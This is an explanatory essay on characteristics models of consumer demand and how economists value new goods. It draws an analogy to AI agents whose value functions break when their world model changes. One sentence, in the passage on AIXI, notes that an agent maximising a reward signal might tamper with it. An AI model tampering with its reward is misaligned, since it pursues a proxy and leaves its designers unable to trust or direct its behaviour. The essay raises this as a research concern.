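# Valuing unforeseen goods: characteristics models of consumer demand and what they suggest for AI values under ontology change

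## Why does a new good pose a problem for a theory of preference?

In characteristics models of consumer demand, people value a good for its properties, such as a car's speed, comfort and running costs, or a breakfast cereal's sweetness and fibre. The economist Kelvin Lancaster published the best-known version in 1966. One of his main reasons was that the standard theory of the time could not deal with a new good, meaning one that was absent when economists observed the buyer's preferences.

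New goods are common. Between 1980 and 1992, American cereal makers launched about 190 brands into a market that already had about 160, and soon withdrew more than half of the new ones, according to Hausman's *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (1996).

Researchers who study artificial agents face a problem of the same form. An AI system's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and that model can change. The economic version is older and simpler, and economists have decades of data on it.

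### Preferences over a fixed list

The theory of consumer choice starts from a list of commodities. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, Debreu (1984) describes the first step as listing all the commodities in the economy, which are finite in number, and choosing a unit of measurement for each. Any bundle of purchases is then a row of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per commodity. Border (2000), in *Brief Notes on the Arrow–Debreu–McKenzie Model of an Economy*, allows commodities to differ by date, place and state of the world, so an umbrella in the rain and the same umbrella in sunshine may be two commodities. However finely commodities are distinguished, the list is fixed before preferences are defined over it.

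A person's preferences rank the points in this space. If the ranking covers every pair of bundles, contains no cycles and makes no sudden jumps, a utility function U can represent it by giving each bundle a number, with higher numbers for preferred bundles. Economists estimate this function from what people buy at different prices and incomes, then use it to predict what they would buy at prices not yet observed.

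Suppose a buyer spends £12 a week on tea and biscuits, which cost £1 a unit each. All her past choices fit the function U = √t + √b, where t and b are the amounts of tea and biscuits, and she buys six of each. If the price of tea doubles, the function predicts exactly how much of each she will buy.

Now a shop starts to sell coffee at 50p a cup. A bundle is no longer two numbers but three, and U accepts only two. It would be wrong to say that U gives coffee a value of zero. U gives a bundle with coffee in it no value of any kind. Somebody has to write a new function, and there are many candidates. Here are three, with c for the amount of coffee and the purchases that each implies on the same £12:

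| New utility function | What it means | Tea | Biscuits | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √t + √b | She has no use for coffee | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| √(t + c) + √b | A cup of coffee is as good to her as a cup of tea | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| √t + √b + √c | Coffee is a separate pleasure | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The predictions differ greatly, but the three functions are identical when c is zero, so every choice she made before the coffee arrived fits all three equally well. Even after watching her buy tea and biscuits for forty years, an economist would have no grounds for preferring one row of the table to another.

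In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966), Lancaster pointed out that when the list of goods grows from n to n + 1, the economist must discard the old utility function and replace it with a completely new one, and that even a full map of the buyer's preferences among the n goods gives no information about the new map. He thought a theory that could make no use of so much information was close to empty.

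Most people would guess that the second row is more likely than the first, because tea and coffee are both hot drinks that contain caffeine. But that guess relies on knowing what tea and coffee are like, and the formal theory has no place for such knowledge. It represents goods as numbered axes, and the mathematics is the same whether the axes stand for tea and coffee or bread and diamonds. *The Nomenclature Assumption in Demand Theory* (Gradoz, 2024) uses the term "nomenclature assumption" for the habit of taking the set of available choices as given, without explaining where it came from. The paper examines this assumption in the characteristics approach as well as in the older theory, so replacing a list of goods with a list of characteristics may not avoid the problem.

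### Pricing absent goods out of reach

Economists had an answer to this complaint before Lancaster made it. They could assume that the buyer's utility function already covers every possible good, including goods nobody has invented yet. Before coffee exists, she buys none because its price is, in effect, infinite. On this view, the arrival of coffee is only a fall in price, which the theory handles very well.

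Lancaster rejected this assumption because it requires people to have preferences over things they cannot imagine and because it has no predictive value. The table illustrates the second objection. At an infinite price the buyer takes no coffee under any of the three functions, so although the assumption guarantees that a suitable function exists, an economist cannot tell from her behaviour before coffee arrives which one is hers.

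A more modest version of this device has long been used to measure living costs. John Hicks proposed it in 1940 (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022, *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*). A price index compares prices in two periods, but a good that went on sale only in the second has no price in the first. Hicks filled in the missing price with the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the good, which economists now call the reservation price. The new good's value to buyers is then the benefit they would get if its price fell from the reservation price to the price in the shops.

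But the reservation price depends on the missing function. For the tea drinker, it is zero under the first function in the table, £1 (the price of tea) under the second, and infinite under the third. It is infinite under the third because √c rises so steeply near zero that she would buy a few drops at any price.

In practice, economists estimate a new good's reservation price after the good has been on sale for a while. Hausman did so for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989. He fitted a demand curve to the brand's sales, extended it to the point where sales would fall to zero, and found a reservation price about twice the actual price. This measures what the cereal was worth to its buyers, but it requires sales data for the new brand, so nobody at General Mills could have made the estimate in 1988.

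Even with sales data, the estimated gain from a new good depends heavily on the assumed shape of the demand curve, because the reservation price is usually far above any price a shop has charged. Diewert and Feenstra consider a new good that takes 10 per cent of all spending and whose sales fall by 2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its price. If that relationship holds at every price, the reservation price is infinite, but the gain to buyers is only 10 per cent of their total spending. If the demand curve is instead a straight line with the same slope at the observed price, the gain is 2.5 per cent. When Diewert and Feenstra fitted two standard utility functions to one grocery store's sales of frozen juice, the estimated gains from new varieties were about six times as large under one as under the other, partly because one function was more flexible in fitting the data.

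### The same gap in a theory of agents

An ontology here is the set of entities and states an agent uses to model the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers agents whose goal is a utility function over the states of such a model, and asks what happens when a better model replaces it. The agent is in an ontological crisis if its goal uses terms that the new ontology lacks or defines differently.

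His example is an agent whose task is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent starts with a classical model of physics, in which temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its utility function depends on that movement too. It then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The region's temperature has not changed, but the agent can no longer evaluate its utility function.

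People can go through something similar. The entry on ontological crises at LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. The believer's aims made sense only within that faith and have to be rebuilt from what is left.

De Blanc's agent faces the same formal difficulty that coffee raised for the tea drinker. A value function assigns values only to the objects in its domain. The tea drinker's function is defined on pairs of numbers, but the new bundles are triples. The agent's function is defined on the states of its old ontology, but the agent now has to choose among states of a new one. Neither function assigns a value to the new options. *Model-based Utility Functions*, also from 2011, notes that this can happen to agents that learn their own model of the environment. If the designer's specification matches no structure in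 the learned model, the agent fails or keeps searching for a match.

de Blanc's closing remarks bring the two problems closer still. A designer, he suggests, could give the agent one large model from the start, assign utilities to only some of its states, and want the agent to extend them to the rest. That is almost exactly the position of an economist who has a buyer's ranking of bundles without coffee and wants her ranking of bundles with it.

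One way out is to pick a domain that never needs extending. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, maximises the signals on its reward channel, and the set of possible signals stays the same however its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build agents care about effects in the world, while a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects and an agent might tamper with it. The utility function over all possible goods also avoids the need for extension. It keeps the subject that economists care about, but nobody can write it down.

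The other solution is to keep the old function unchanged and convert the new object into something the function accepts. De Blanc does this with a translation map, a rule that expresses each state of the new ontology in terms of the old one. Lancaster had used the same approach for goods forty-five years earlier.

### Three kinds of novelty

Lancaster proposed that people have preferences over characteristics, the properties of goods that they value, and want goods only for the characteristics they supply. A new good is then another source of characteristics that people already care about. An economist who knows how much of each characteristic it supplies, and how much each buyer cares about one more unit of each (her taste weights), can therefore work out who would buy it and at what price.

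Whether this works depends on what is new about the new thing.

The easiest case for a theory of preference is a new good that combines known characteristics. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, call this repackaging. Their example is the electronic calculator, which did what slide rules and rotary calculating machines had already done. They also describe the automobile by five attributes of transport (cost, speed, comfort, by-products and flexibility). Horses went wherever the rider liked but were slow, dirty and expensive to keep. Trains were fast and, on long trips, comfortable, but they ran between fixed points at fixed times. A car offered much of the speed of the train with the flexibility of the horse. That combination was new, but people had been making choices about each of its characteristics for decades. The car is therefore a new point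 in the space of characteristics that the old value function already covers.

A good may also bring a characteristic that no earlier good had. Bresnahan and Gordon suggest the first antibiotic as an example, since no previous drug could kill bacteria. Nobody had been able to buy that property before, so its taste weight can't be estimated from past purchases. The list of characteristics grows from k to k + 1, and Lancaster's objection to defining preferences over goods then applies equally to his own proposal to define them over characteristics.

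It is not always clear whether a new good has a new characteristic or repackages old ones. Penicillin has a new characteristic if we describe it by its power to kill bacteria, but if we describe it by the patient's chance of surviving an infection, it offers more of something people have always wanted and had long paid doctors and nurses for. Bresnahan and Gordon concede that one can argue either side for most important inventions. Radio, for example, was either wholly new or a faster newspaper, a more versatile player piano and a cheap concert hall with poor sound. The choice seems to lie with whoever lists the characteristics. A broad characteristic such as "chance of survival" makes almost any drug a repackaging, but only because somebody has already worked out how much a dose improves that chance, which is most of what is unknown about an untried drug.

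The third possibility is that a new description of the world redefines the characteristics themselves. For example, a shopper who avoids fat may learn that fats can be saturated or unsaturated, and that the two kinds affect the heart differently. The foods on sale haven't changed, but her old dislike of "fat" no longer settles whether she should buy olive oil.

LessWrong's *ontology identification* entry gives a sharper version of the problem, about an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them, so they treat carbon as a basic ingredient of the world and define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond with four other carbon atoms. Later, the system's model comes to include nuclear physics. The commonsense repair is to let "carbon" mean any nucleus with six protons, though the entry says nobody has a general formula that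 would produce such repairs. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same kinds of bonds, but the programmers never considered whether diamond made of it should count, because they had no notion of a neutron. Any answer adds something to the goal, which is why LessWrong treats the redefinition as a decision about values.

Redefining a characteristic also affects more of a buyer's existing valuations than adding a new good does. When coffee came on sale, the buyer's ranking of tea against biscuits did not change, and only bundles containing coffee lacked a value. But a shopper who has to rethink what she meant by "fat" must re-evaluate all the food already in her kitchen.

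## How does Lancaster's model carry preferences over to a new good?

Lancaster separated what goods contain from how much people want those contents, which the older theory had treated as one. His model records the contents in a table and the wants in a utility function. When a new good comes on sale, the table gains a column and the utility function stays the same.

In 1956, Terence Gorman worked out much the same model as Lancaster's in a paper on the egg market, which was not published until 1980.

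### Goods, activities and characteristics

Lancaster's consumer buys goods, uses them in activities, and gets characteristics from the activities. Eating an apple is an activity that takes one good. Making a cup of sweet tea takes several. If x lists the amounts of the goods, y the amounts of the activities and z the amounts of the characteristics, two tables of numbers connect them:

x = Ay

z = By

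The matrix A gives the amount of each good that one unit of each activity uses up. The matrix B, which Lancaster called the consumption technology, gives the amount of each characteristic that one unit of each activity supplies. The consumer's utility U(z) depends only on the characteristics z. She chooses activities to maximize U(z), and the goods they require must fit within her budget.

Most applications assume that every activity uses exactly one good. The matrix A then drops out, leaving z = Bx, where each column of B describes a single good.

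A new good therefore only adds a column to B. U's inputs stay the same, so U already assigns a value to any bundle that includes the new good, as long as somebody can fill in that column.

### A new cereal

Suppose a buyer has £12 to spend on breakfast cereal and cares about sweetness and fibre. The shop sells two cereals, A and B (these letters don't refer to the matrices).

| Good | Price per box | Sweetness per box | Fibre per box | What £12 buys (sweetness, fibre) |
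|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £2 | 4 | 1 | (24, 6) |
| B | £3 | 1.5 | 6 | (6, 24) |

If she spends half her money on each, she gets three boxes of A and two of B, which together supply 15 units of sweetness and 15 of fibre. By changing the split she can reach any point on the straight line from (24, 6) to (6, 24). This line is the efficiency frontier, along which she can get more of one characteristic only by giving up some of the other. Everybody with £12 faces the same frontier, and each person chooses a point on it according to their tastes.

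Now a manufacturer plans good C, with 3 units of sweetness and 3 of fibre in each box. At £3 a box, £12 would buy (12, 12). Nobody would want that, because £12 split equally between A and B buys (15, 15). At £2 a box, £12 would buy (18, 18), which no mix of A and B can match. At £2.40 a box, £12 would buy five boxes of C, which provide (15, 15), the same as the equal split.

A shorter way to find this threshold is to price a mix of A and B that matches C. Six-tenths of a box of A and four-tenths of a box of B together contain the same sweetness and fibre as one box of C, and each portion costs £1.20. So nobody should pay more than £2.40 for C, however much they value sweetness or fibre. An economist could calculate this limit from the labels and prices alone.

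LibreTexts' *Lancaster's (1966) Characteristics Model* shows that a new good can equal or beat its rivals in every characteristic and still fail if it costs too much. In its example, Red Delicious and Golden Delicious apples cost $6 each. The red apple has two units of sweetness and one of crispness, and the golden apple has one of sweetness and two of crispness. A new Fuji apple has two units of both, but at $10 it lies inside the frontier and nobody buys it. At $8 it offers the same value as a mix of the other two, and at $7 people who like a balance of sweetness and crispness buy it.

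### What past purchases add

Below £2.40, whether somebody buys C depends on her tastes, though the economist may already know enough about them from her past purchases. A pricing rule that goes back to Gorman's paper connects those purchases to her tastes. Blow, Browning and Crawford treat this rule as the most important feature of the whole approach in *Revealed preference analysis of characteristics models* (2005). A characteristic's shadow price is what one more unit of it is worth to a particular buyer in money. If she buys a good, its price must equal the value of its contents at her shadow prices. If she doesn't buy it, its price must be at least that high.

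Write s for the shadow price of sweetness and f for that of fibre. Anyone who buys both A and B must satisfy

4s + f = 2

1.5s + 6f = 3

The only solution is 40p for each. Her reservation price for a box of C is therefore 3 × 40p + 3 × 40p = £2.40. Unlike Hausman's figure for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, this one comes from purchases of the old goods alone.

The economist learns less from somebody who buys only A. The first equation holds for her, but B's contents are known only to be worth no more than £3 to her. If she doesn't dislike fibre, a unit of sweetness is worth between 40p and 50p to her, and a box of C between about £1.50 and £2.40. The range is the same for somebody who buys only B and doesn't dislike sweetness. To narrow the range, the economist needs to know the buyer's taste weights. If C is priced at £2, for example, a buyer of A stays with A if she values a unit of sweetness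 more than twice as highly as a unit of fibre, and otherwise starts to buy C.

| Price of C | Who buys it | What the economist has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Above £2.40 | Nobody | Contents and prices |
| £1.50 to £2.40 | Everyone who used to buy both A and B, and some who bought only one | Also past purchases, and taste weights for people who bought only one cereal |
| Below £1.50 | Everyone, and they buy nothing else | Contents and prices, and that people like more of both characteristics |

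The bottom row holds because, at a price below £1.50, the £12 buys more than 24 units of each characteristic, which is more sweetness than A can supply and more fibre than B can.

The model also gives a value for the new good. A buyer who used to split her money equally can get her old (15, 15) for £10 once C costs £2. C's arrival is worth £2 a week to her, which is her compensating variation.

Some of these predictions are suspiciously sharp. Take a buyer who used to spend £8 on A and £4 on B, for 18 units of sweetness and 12 of fibre. As soon as the price of C falls below £2.40, she stops buying B and gets almost the same amounts of both from about £4 of A and £8 of C. A penny's difference in the price of C can therefore decide whether it is her largest purchase or she buys none at all. Polisson (2011), in *Goods versus characteristics*, notes that such all-or-nothing switches are common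 in characteristics models. They follow from the assumption that she doesn't care which box her fibre comes from.

It also helps that C lies between A and B in its ratio of sweetness to fibre. If the new cereal instead had 6 units of sweetness and no fibre, no mix of A and B would match it. A buyer who likes fibre would pay at most £3, because one and a half boxes of A cost £3 and supply the same sweetness plus some fibre. A buyer who dislikes fibre might pay more, but we can't tell from her purchases how much more, because she has only bought A and has never had the chance to buy sweetness without fibre.

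### What has to be true for this to work

Lancaster assumed that the consumption technology is objective. Everyone gets the same sweetness and fibre from a box of A, and people differ only in how much they want each. If shoppers are mistaken or disagree about the contents, the label is a poor guide to what they will buy.

He also assumed that the technology is linear, so that two boxes supply twice as much of each characteristic as one, and the characteristics of different goods add up. This suits fibre, which can be measured in grams, but it suits some other characteristics, such as speed, less well. Two slow cars do not add up to a fast one, so nobody can match a sports car by combining several family cars.

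Lancaster's model carries preferences over to a new good only if the good has no new characteristic and taste weights stay the same when it arrives. If C contained something that neither A nor B had, such as a drug that lowered cholesterol, a mix of A and B could no longer reproduce it and the £2.40 ceiling would no longer apply. The drug would raise the same problem as the first antibiotic.

Lancaster himself noted the further complication that goods in combination may have characteristics that none of them has separately. His example was a dinner party, which combines a meal with a social gathering. A meal has nutritional and aesthetic characteristics, but a dinner party may offer something more, such as good conversation over food, that people cannot get by eating alone and then meeting their friends.

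This is why his model includes activities as well as goods. "Dinner party" can have its own column in B, separate from the columns for "meal" and "gathering". But including activities makes the forecast harder. When coffee reaches the tea drinker's shop, the economist needs a column for coffee, another for coffee with a biscuit, and possibly one for every other combination she might think of. The contents of coffee alone don't determine the columns for these combinations. If the pleasure of coffee comes mainly from drinking it with friends after dinner, even an accurate chemical analysis of the drink will miss it. Most of the empirical work uses the one-good-per-activity version, which avoids this problem by assuming that there are no such effects.

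### Why a narrower theory can predict more

Lancaster's model implies much more about C than the older theory, which implies nothing, because Lancaster's model restricts the kinds of preferences the buyer may have. It uses no additional information about her.

Any utility function U over characteristics also defines a utility function over goods, because a bundle of goods x contains characteristics Bx and so has utility U(Bx). Blow and colleagues prove that if a utility function over characteristics can explain a set of purchases, so can one over goods. The converse is false. A utility function over goods can represent the preferences of a buyer who loves A and hates C for reasons unrelated to sweetness or fibre, but Lancaster's model cannot.

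Suppose that each cup of tea gives the tea drinker one unit of "hot drink" and each biscuit one unit of "snack", and that her utility is the square root of her units of hot drink plus the square root of her units of snack. With t cups of tea, b biscuits and c cups of coffee, her utility is √(t + c) + √b if a cup of coffee also supplies one unit of hot drink, and √t + √b if coffee supplies neither characteristic. The assumption that coffee has no new characteristic rules out √t + √b + √c, which treats coffee as a separate pleasure and so would need a third characteristic. The economist no longer has to guess her preferences over coffee, but does have to find out how much of each existing characteristic coffee supplies.

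How much the model rules out depends on how many characteristics there are. Polisson lists three cases that Lancaster distinguished:

- With fewer characteristics than goods, a consumer can often reach the same characteristics in many different ways, and the model restricts what she may do.
- With equal numbers, the model collapses into the older theory with a change of units.
- With more characteristics than goods, there are some combinations of characteristics that no purchase can supply.

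Before C arrived, the cereal example had two goods and two characteristics, so almost any pattern of purchases of A and B would have fitted the model. It would have ruled out little more than a dislike of sweetness or fibre. An economist could have watched people buy cereal for years without learning whether they really think in terms of sweetness and fibre or simply like A and B, because the two theories differ only in what they imply about C.

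Polisson shows the trade-off in a simulation where a made-up consumer with known preferences over characteristics faces a change in the price of an existing good. Without assumptions about the shape of the utility function, the older theory puts very little limit on her purchases at a price not yet observed. She might buy none of the good or spend everything on it. Adding the characteristics structure narrows this range at both ends, but the extra precision is useful only if the restriction is true.

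### A week's vegetables

One way to find out is to check whether people buy the existing goods as the model predicts. Two predictions are easy to test. Nobody should buy a dominated good, one like C at £3 whose contents are available more cheaply elsewhere. Nobody should buy more kinds of good than there are characteristics, unless the prices happen to line up exactly. With two characteristics, the best point on the frontier is always either a single good or a mix of two neighbours.

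Lancaster used food for several of his own examples, so it was a natural choice for testing his model. Wierenga's *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model* (1984) used interviews with 300 Dutch housewives from a market-research panel. Each had 15 guilders to spend on vegetables for a family of four, and planned the week's purchases day by day from a list of fifteen vegetables with realistic prices.

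The respondents also rated the vegetables on sixteen scales, from iron content to suitability for a festive meal. Statistical analysis reduced these to three characteristics, which Wierenga called distinction (expensive and festive), energy (substantial and filling) and micro-components (vitamins and iron). He added a fourth, whether the respondent liked the taste. He then estimated each woman's taste weights from her choices between pairs of vegetables. The weights reproduced her ranking of single vegetables well, with a correlation of about 0.8.

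They were much worse at predicting her shopping. The simplest version of the model, in which each additional unit of a characteristic is worth as much as the last, predicted that she would buy only one kind of vegetable for the whole week. A version in which she could have too much of a characteristic predicted an average of 1.96 kinds, but the actual average was 8.49. With only four characteristics, the model normally allows at most four kinds, so better estimates of the respondents' tastes could not have raised the prediction enough.

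Dominated vegetables sold well too. Eleven of the other fourteen vegetables each gave more distinction, energy and micro-components for the money than cucumber, yet 114 of the 150 respondents in the main analysis bought cucumber. Only 20 bought asparagus, which no other single vegetable dominated. This evidence is weaker than the count of kinds, because a rating scale has no natural zero, and when Wierenga moved the zero points, the number of vegetables that dominated cucumber fell to one.

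He suspected that people also want variety for its own sake, and changed the model so that each respondent maximised

wU(z) + (1 − w)V(x)

where V(x) is higher when she spreads her purchases more evenly over the fifteen vegetables, and w is the weight on characteristics. This fitted much better. The average error in the predicted quantity of each vegetable fell from 2.26 to 0.87 units, where a unit is the amount in which shoppers usually buy the vegetable, such as a kilogram of carrots or one head of lettuce. The predicted number of kinds rose to about eight, but that is no independent success, because Wierenga had chosen w to bring the number close to 8.49. The value he needed was only 0.25, which left three-quarters of the weight on variety. The results were almost as good for the other 150 respondents, whose purchases he had not used to build the model.

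A reviewer then suggested a much cruder rule, in which each respondent buys all the vegetables whose taste she likes and spends the same amount on each. The rule ignores vitamins, energy and distinction. Its average error was 0.63 units, lower than that of every version of the characteristics model.

For anyone forecasting sales of a new vegetable, this is more worrying than the missing variety. The important information was whether the respondent liked the taste of each vegetable, and she can't say that about one she has never eaten. The variety term, V(x), has a related weakness because it is a preference over goods. When a sixteenth vegetable arrives, somebody has to decide whether it counts as a new kind or as another sort of cabbage, and a table of characteristics does not settle that.

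Wierenga offers a possible defence of the model. Someone who buys vegetables every day may have little reason to think about the vitamin C in any one of them, since a varied diet will probably contain enough. People may pay closer attention to what a product contains when they buy a single expensive one and have to live with it. The rule about the number of kinds also matters less for such purchases, as most people only want one car. Measurement may also be partly to blame, because he estimated the taste weights from choices between single vegetables and then applied them to a week's basket, which is a different sort of choice.

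### Milk in Denmark and Britain

Wierenga had to choose a mathematical form for the utility function, and that choice, rather than the model itself, could have caused a poor fit. Blow and colleagues found a way to test the model without choosing a form, by extending an older test for inconsistent choices. A household's choices are inconsistent if it buys one basket in January when it could have afforded a second, then buys the second in February when the first would have cost less. No fixed utility function can explain both choices. If a household's purchases contain no such contradictions, including longer cycles such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, then some utility function fits them all.

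The characteristics model also requires a set of shadow prices for each month that obeys Gorman's rule. The test then treats these shadow prices as ordinary prices and the characteristics as goods, and looks for the same kind of contradiction. A computer can check whether suitable shadow prices exist by using linear programming, a standard technique for solving large sets of inequalities.

The additional requirement can be hard to meet. Suppose a customer buys A, B and C on the same day, when C costs £2. Her purchases of A and B imply that sweetness and fibre are worth 40p a unit, so C's contents should be worth £2.40 to her. But they should also be worth £2, because she bought C at that price and did not spend all her money on it. No shadow prices satisfy both conditions, so a single trip to the shop is enough to refute the model, whereas the older theory can only fail over two or more trips.

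Blow and colleagues applied the test to 2,500 Danish households that scanned their shopping at home in 1999 and 2000. The data covered six types of milk, with three levels of fat in conventional and organic versions. They described each type by three characteristics: fat, organic production, and "milkiness", which covers everything that all milk has in common. They analysed each household separately, so tastes could differ between households.

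The scanners recorded prices only for the milk a household bought. Under a lenient test, which allows missing prices to take any value, 94 per cent of households were consistent with some utility function over the six milks, and 76 per cent with one over the three characteristics. When Blow and colleagues filled in the missing prices with the median price for the region and month, the figures fell to 71 and 60 per cent. Under both tests, more than four-fifths of the households that behaved consistently also fitted a very simple characteristics model, a far better result than Wierenga's.

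For 1,385 households they could work out exact shadow prices in at least some months. On average, a litre of milkiness was worth 5.10 kroner, each percentage point of fat 0.43 kroner, and organic production 0.99 kroner. By the rule used for good C, a new conventional milk with 0.5 per cent fat would be worth about 5.30 kroner a litre to a household with average valuations. But households differed greatly. About 17 per cent of the estimated values for organic production were negative, so the average would be a poor guide to who would buy a new organic milk.

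One way to account for the households that fail is to suppose that they care about something nobody has recorded, such as quality. Blow and colleagues show that if a household buys every good in every period and is consistent in the ordinary sense, the researcher can always make the model fit its choices by adding enough unobserved characteristics. Gorman had considered adding as many as one for each good, and suggested keeping these "small". But this doesn't help with a new good, because nobody knows how much of an unobserved characteristic it will contain. If each good has a characteristic of its own, the new good's will be one that nobody has ever bought.

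A pass can also mean little, because a household can buy almost anything without contradicting itself if prices hardly change. Polisson examined this using data on 5,648 British couples with children, who bought whole, semi-skimmed and skimmed milk between November 2006 and October 2007. He used two characteristics, milkiness and fat. With missing prices filled in, 90 per cent of households passed the test for preferences over goods and 52 per cent passed the test for preferences over characteristics.

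The characteristics model has the lower pass rate, but it could not have had a higher one, because any household that passes its stricter test also passes the looser one. Polisson therefore measured how hard each test was to pass. For every household, he simulated random purchases with the same total cost and calculated the share that passed. He then subtracted that share from the actual pass rate. A theory scores well on this measure if real households pass its test much more often than random purchases do.

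About 86 per cent of the random patterns passed the goods test, so the goods model scored only 0.04. Almost none passed the characteristics test, so the characteristics model scored 0.52, which is far better by this measure.

Polisson then looked at why the random patterns had failed. With two characteristics, a household should normally buy at most two of the three milks. A random pattern nearly always includes some of each, so it fails regardless of how much fat each milk contains. Any theory that limited households to one or two kinds would have had the same advantage. When he confined the random purchases to the kinds of milk that each household had actually bought, and used the lenient test for missing prices, the pass rates were 97.7 per cent for goods and 88.3 per cent for characteristics, compared with 94.8 and 86.1 per cent for the random patterns. The characteristics model now scored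 0.007 lower than the goods model. Polisson calls this a lower bound on its relative performance, since the lenient test makes it especially easy for random patterns to pass under the characteristics model, but he concludes that its better fit had come entirely from having fewer dimensions.

This matters for new goods because the two parts of the model have different uses. The small number of dimensions implies that a household will stick to one or two milks. An economist would use the table of what each milk contains to work out how a fourth milk, with a different amount of fat, would compare with the three already on sale, but in the British data the table added nothing to the fit. This may be because whole and semi-skimmed milk both cost about 31p a pint and skimmed about 32p, so the households' choices seldom revealed what a gram of fat was worth to them.

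## Do market prices reveal what a good not yet on sale would be worth?

Milk in Britain cost almost the same whatever its fat content, but in other markets prices vary more with a product's characteristics. Fast computers, for example, used to cost far more than slow ones, so an economist could try to estimate what speed was worth by comparing prices, without tracking any household's purchases.

Economists call this hedonic regression. Andrew Court applied it to cars in 1939 and Zvi Griliches revived it in 1961, as Pakes (2003) recounts in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*. They wanted to improve inflation figures. If this year's car costs more than last year's but also has a better engine, some of the extra money pays for the engine and isn't inflation. Court and Griliches suggested fitting an equation that relates price to characteristics and year,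 then using it to estimate how much the price of an unchanged car had risen.

The fitted equation, called the hedonic price function, gives a price for any combination of the listed characteristics, including combinations nobody has made yet. It therefore looks like a ready-made way to value a new good.

### A computer twice as fast

Suppose an economist collects the prices and speeds of this year's computers and finds that

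ln(price) = a + 0.5 × ln(speed)

where a is a constant. Doubling the speed then multiplies the price by 2^0.5, or 1.41. If a 100-megahertz machine costs £1,000, the equation predicts £1,414 for a 200-megahertz one. If a manufacturer launches the faster machine at £1,000 instead, its buyers pay 71 per cent of what that speed would have cost before. A statistician would record a quality-adjusted price fall of 29 per cent, although the price tag still reads £1,000.

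The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the US consumer price index, gives a larger example in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI*. A shop replaces a 27-inch cathode-ray-tube television priced at $250 with a 42-inch plasma set priced at $1,250. The Bureau's equation implies that the plasma set would have cost $1,345 in the previous period, so the fivefold increase in price enters the index as a fall of 7.1 per cent.

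A good's price depends on what it costs to make and how much competition the seller faces, as well as on buyers' tastes. The estimates in a hedonic equation therefore don't measure tastes alone, although the Bureau describes its own as values of the utility that buyers derive from each characteristic. This means an economist can't find what a new good would be worth to buyers just by adding up the estimates for its characteristics.

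### Where bids meet offers

Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, set out how buyers and sellers jointly produce the price function. In the simplest version, each buyer wants one unit of a product with characteristics z and pays the market price p(z). She spends the rest of her income y on other things. Her bid for any product is the payment θ(z) that would leave her exactly as satisfied as she is with the product she chose:

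U(y − θ(z), z) = u*

where u* is her satisfaction with that choice. Her bid equals the market price for the product she chose. For every other product it is no higher than the price, since otherwise she would have bought that one instead. Her bid curve therefore touches the price function from below, and where two smooth curves touch, they have the same slope. At that point, a little more of a characteristic is worth exactly what the market charges for it.

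A seller's offer curve gives the prices at which the firm would earn the same profit from different designs, and the curve touches the price function from above. Buyers who care a lot about speed buy from firms that are good at making fast machines, and the price function runs through all the points where such matched buyers and sellers trade.

To see what this means for the 1.41, suppose two people buy computers at the prices in the example. A machine is worth 500 × ln(speed) pounds to the first buyer and 707 × ln(speed) pounds to the second. Each picks the machine whose value to them exceeds its price by the most, so the first buys a 100-megahertz machine and the second buys a 200-megahertz one.

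| Speed | Market price | First buyer's bid | Second buyer's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megahertz | £1,000 | £1,000 | £924 |
| 200 megahertz | £1,414 | £1,347 | £1,414 |

Doubling the speed adds £414 to the market price. The first buyer would pay £347 for the extra speed and the second £490. If a new 200-megahertz machine came out at £1,380, a statistician would record a price cut of 2.4 per cent, but the first buyer still wouldn't want it.

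The price function correctly measures what one extra megahertz is worth to each buyer. At 100 megahertz, one more costs about £5, which is its value to the first buyer. At 200, one more costs about £3.54, which is its value to the second.

Everyone who bought both cereals A and B had the same shadow prices, because they could mix the two boxes. Rosen's model is for products such as cars, which buyers can't mix. The price function can therefore curve, and buyers with different tastes choose points on it with different slopes.

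If all buyers had the same tastes and income, the price function would match their shared bid curve, and prices would reveal what people want. If all sellers had the same costs, it would match their shared offer curve and reveal only those costs. Rosen concludes that when both buyers and sellers vary, as they do in most markets, the price function typically identifies neither demand nor supply.

Triplett (1976), in *Consumer Demand and Characteristics of Consumption Goods*, explains the distinction with an imaginary grocer who fills shopping carts in advance and puts one price on each. An economist could compare carts to work out what the grocer is charging for a tin of soup. That would help show which groceries a shopper can afford, but not which cart she will choose. Triplett argues that a hedonic function belongs with the budget constraint in consumer theory. In the computer example, the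 1.41 describes what the market offers, and predicting who would accept that offer would require knowledge of preferences.

### From prices back to tastes

Rosen thought economists could still recover preferences in two steps. They would first estimate the price function and calculate its slope at the product each buyer chose. They would then treat those slopes as ordinary prices and estimate an equation relating them to the product's characteristics and the buyer's income, age and education, along with a similar equation for sellers.

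The second step can easily produce a false result. In the computer example, the slope of the price function is 50/√speed. If an economist plots the slope each buyer faced against the speed she bought, the curve falls from £5 at 100 megahertz to £3.54 at 200. It looks like a demand curve but only reproduces the slope of the price function, because each point comes from a different buyer, observed once. The first buyer's real demand curve is 500/speed, so at 200 megahertz she would pay only £2.50 for one more megahertz.

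Data on income and education help to tell these people apart, but some differences in taste always go unrecorded. The economist Dennis Epple analysed the resulting problem in 1987. A buyer who is unusually keen on speed chooses a faster machine, and with it the slope of the price schedule she faces, so her unrecorded taste affects both quantities that economists are trying to relate. The usual remedy is to use variation in sellers' costs that is unrelated to tastes. But in these markets keen buyers tend to buy from the firms that make fast machines cheaply, so a seller's costs are related to its buyers' tastes.

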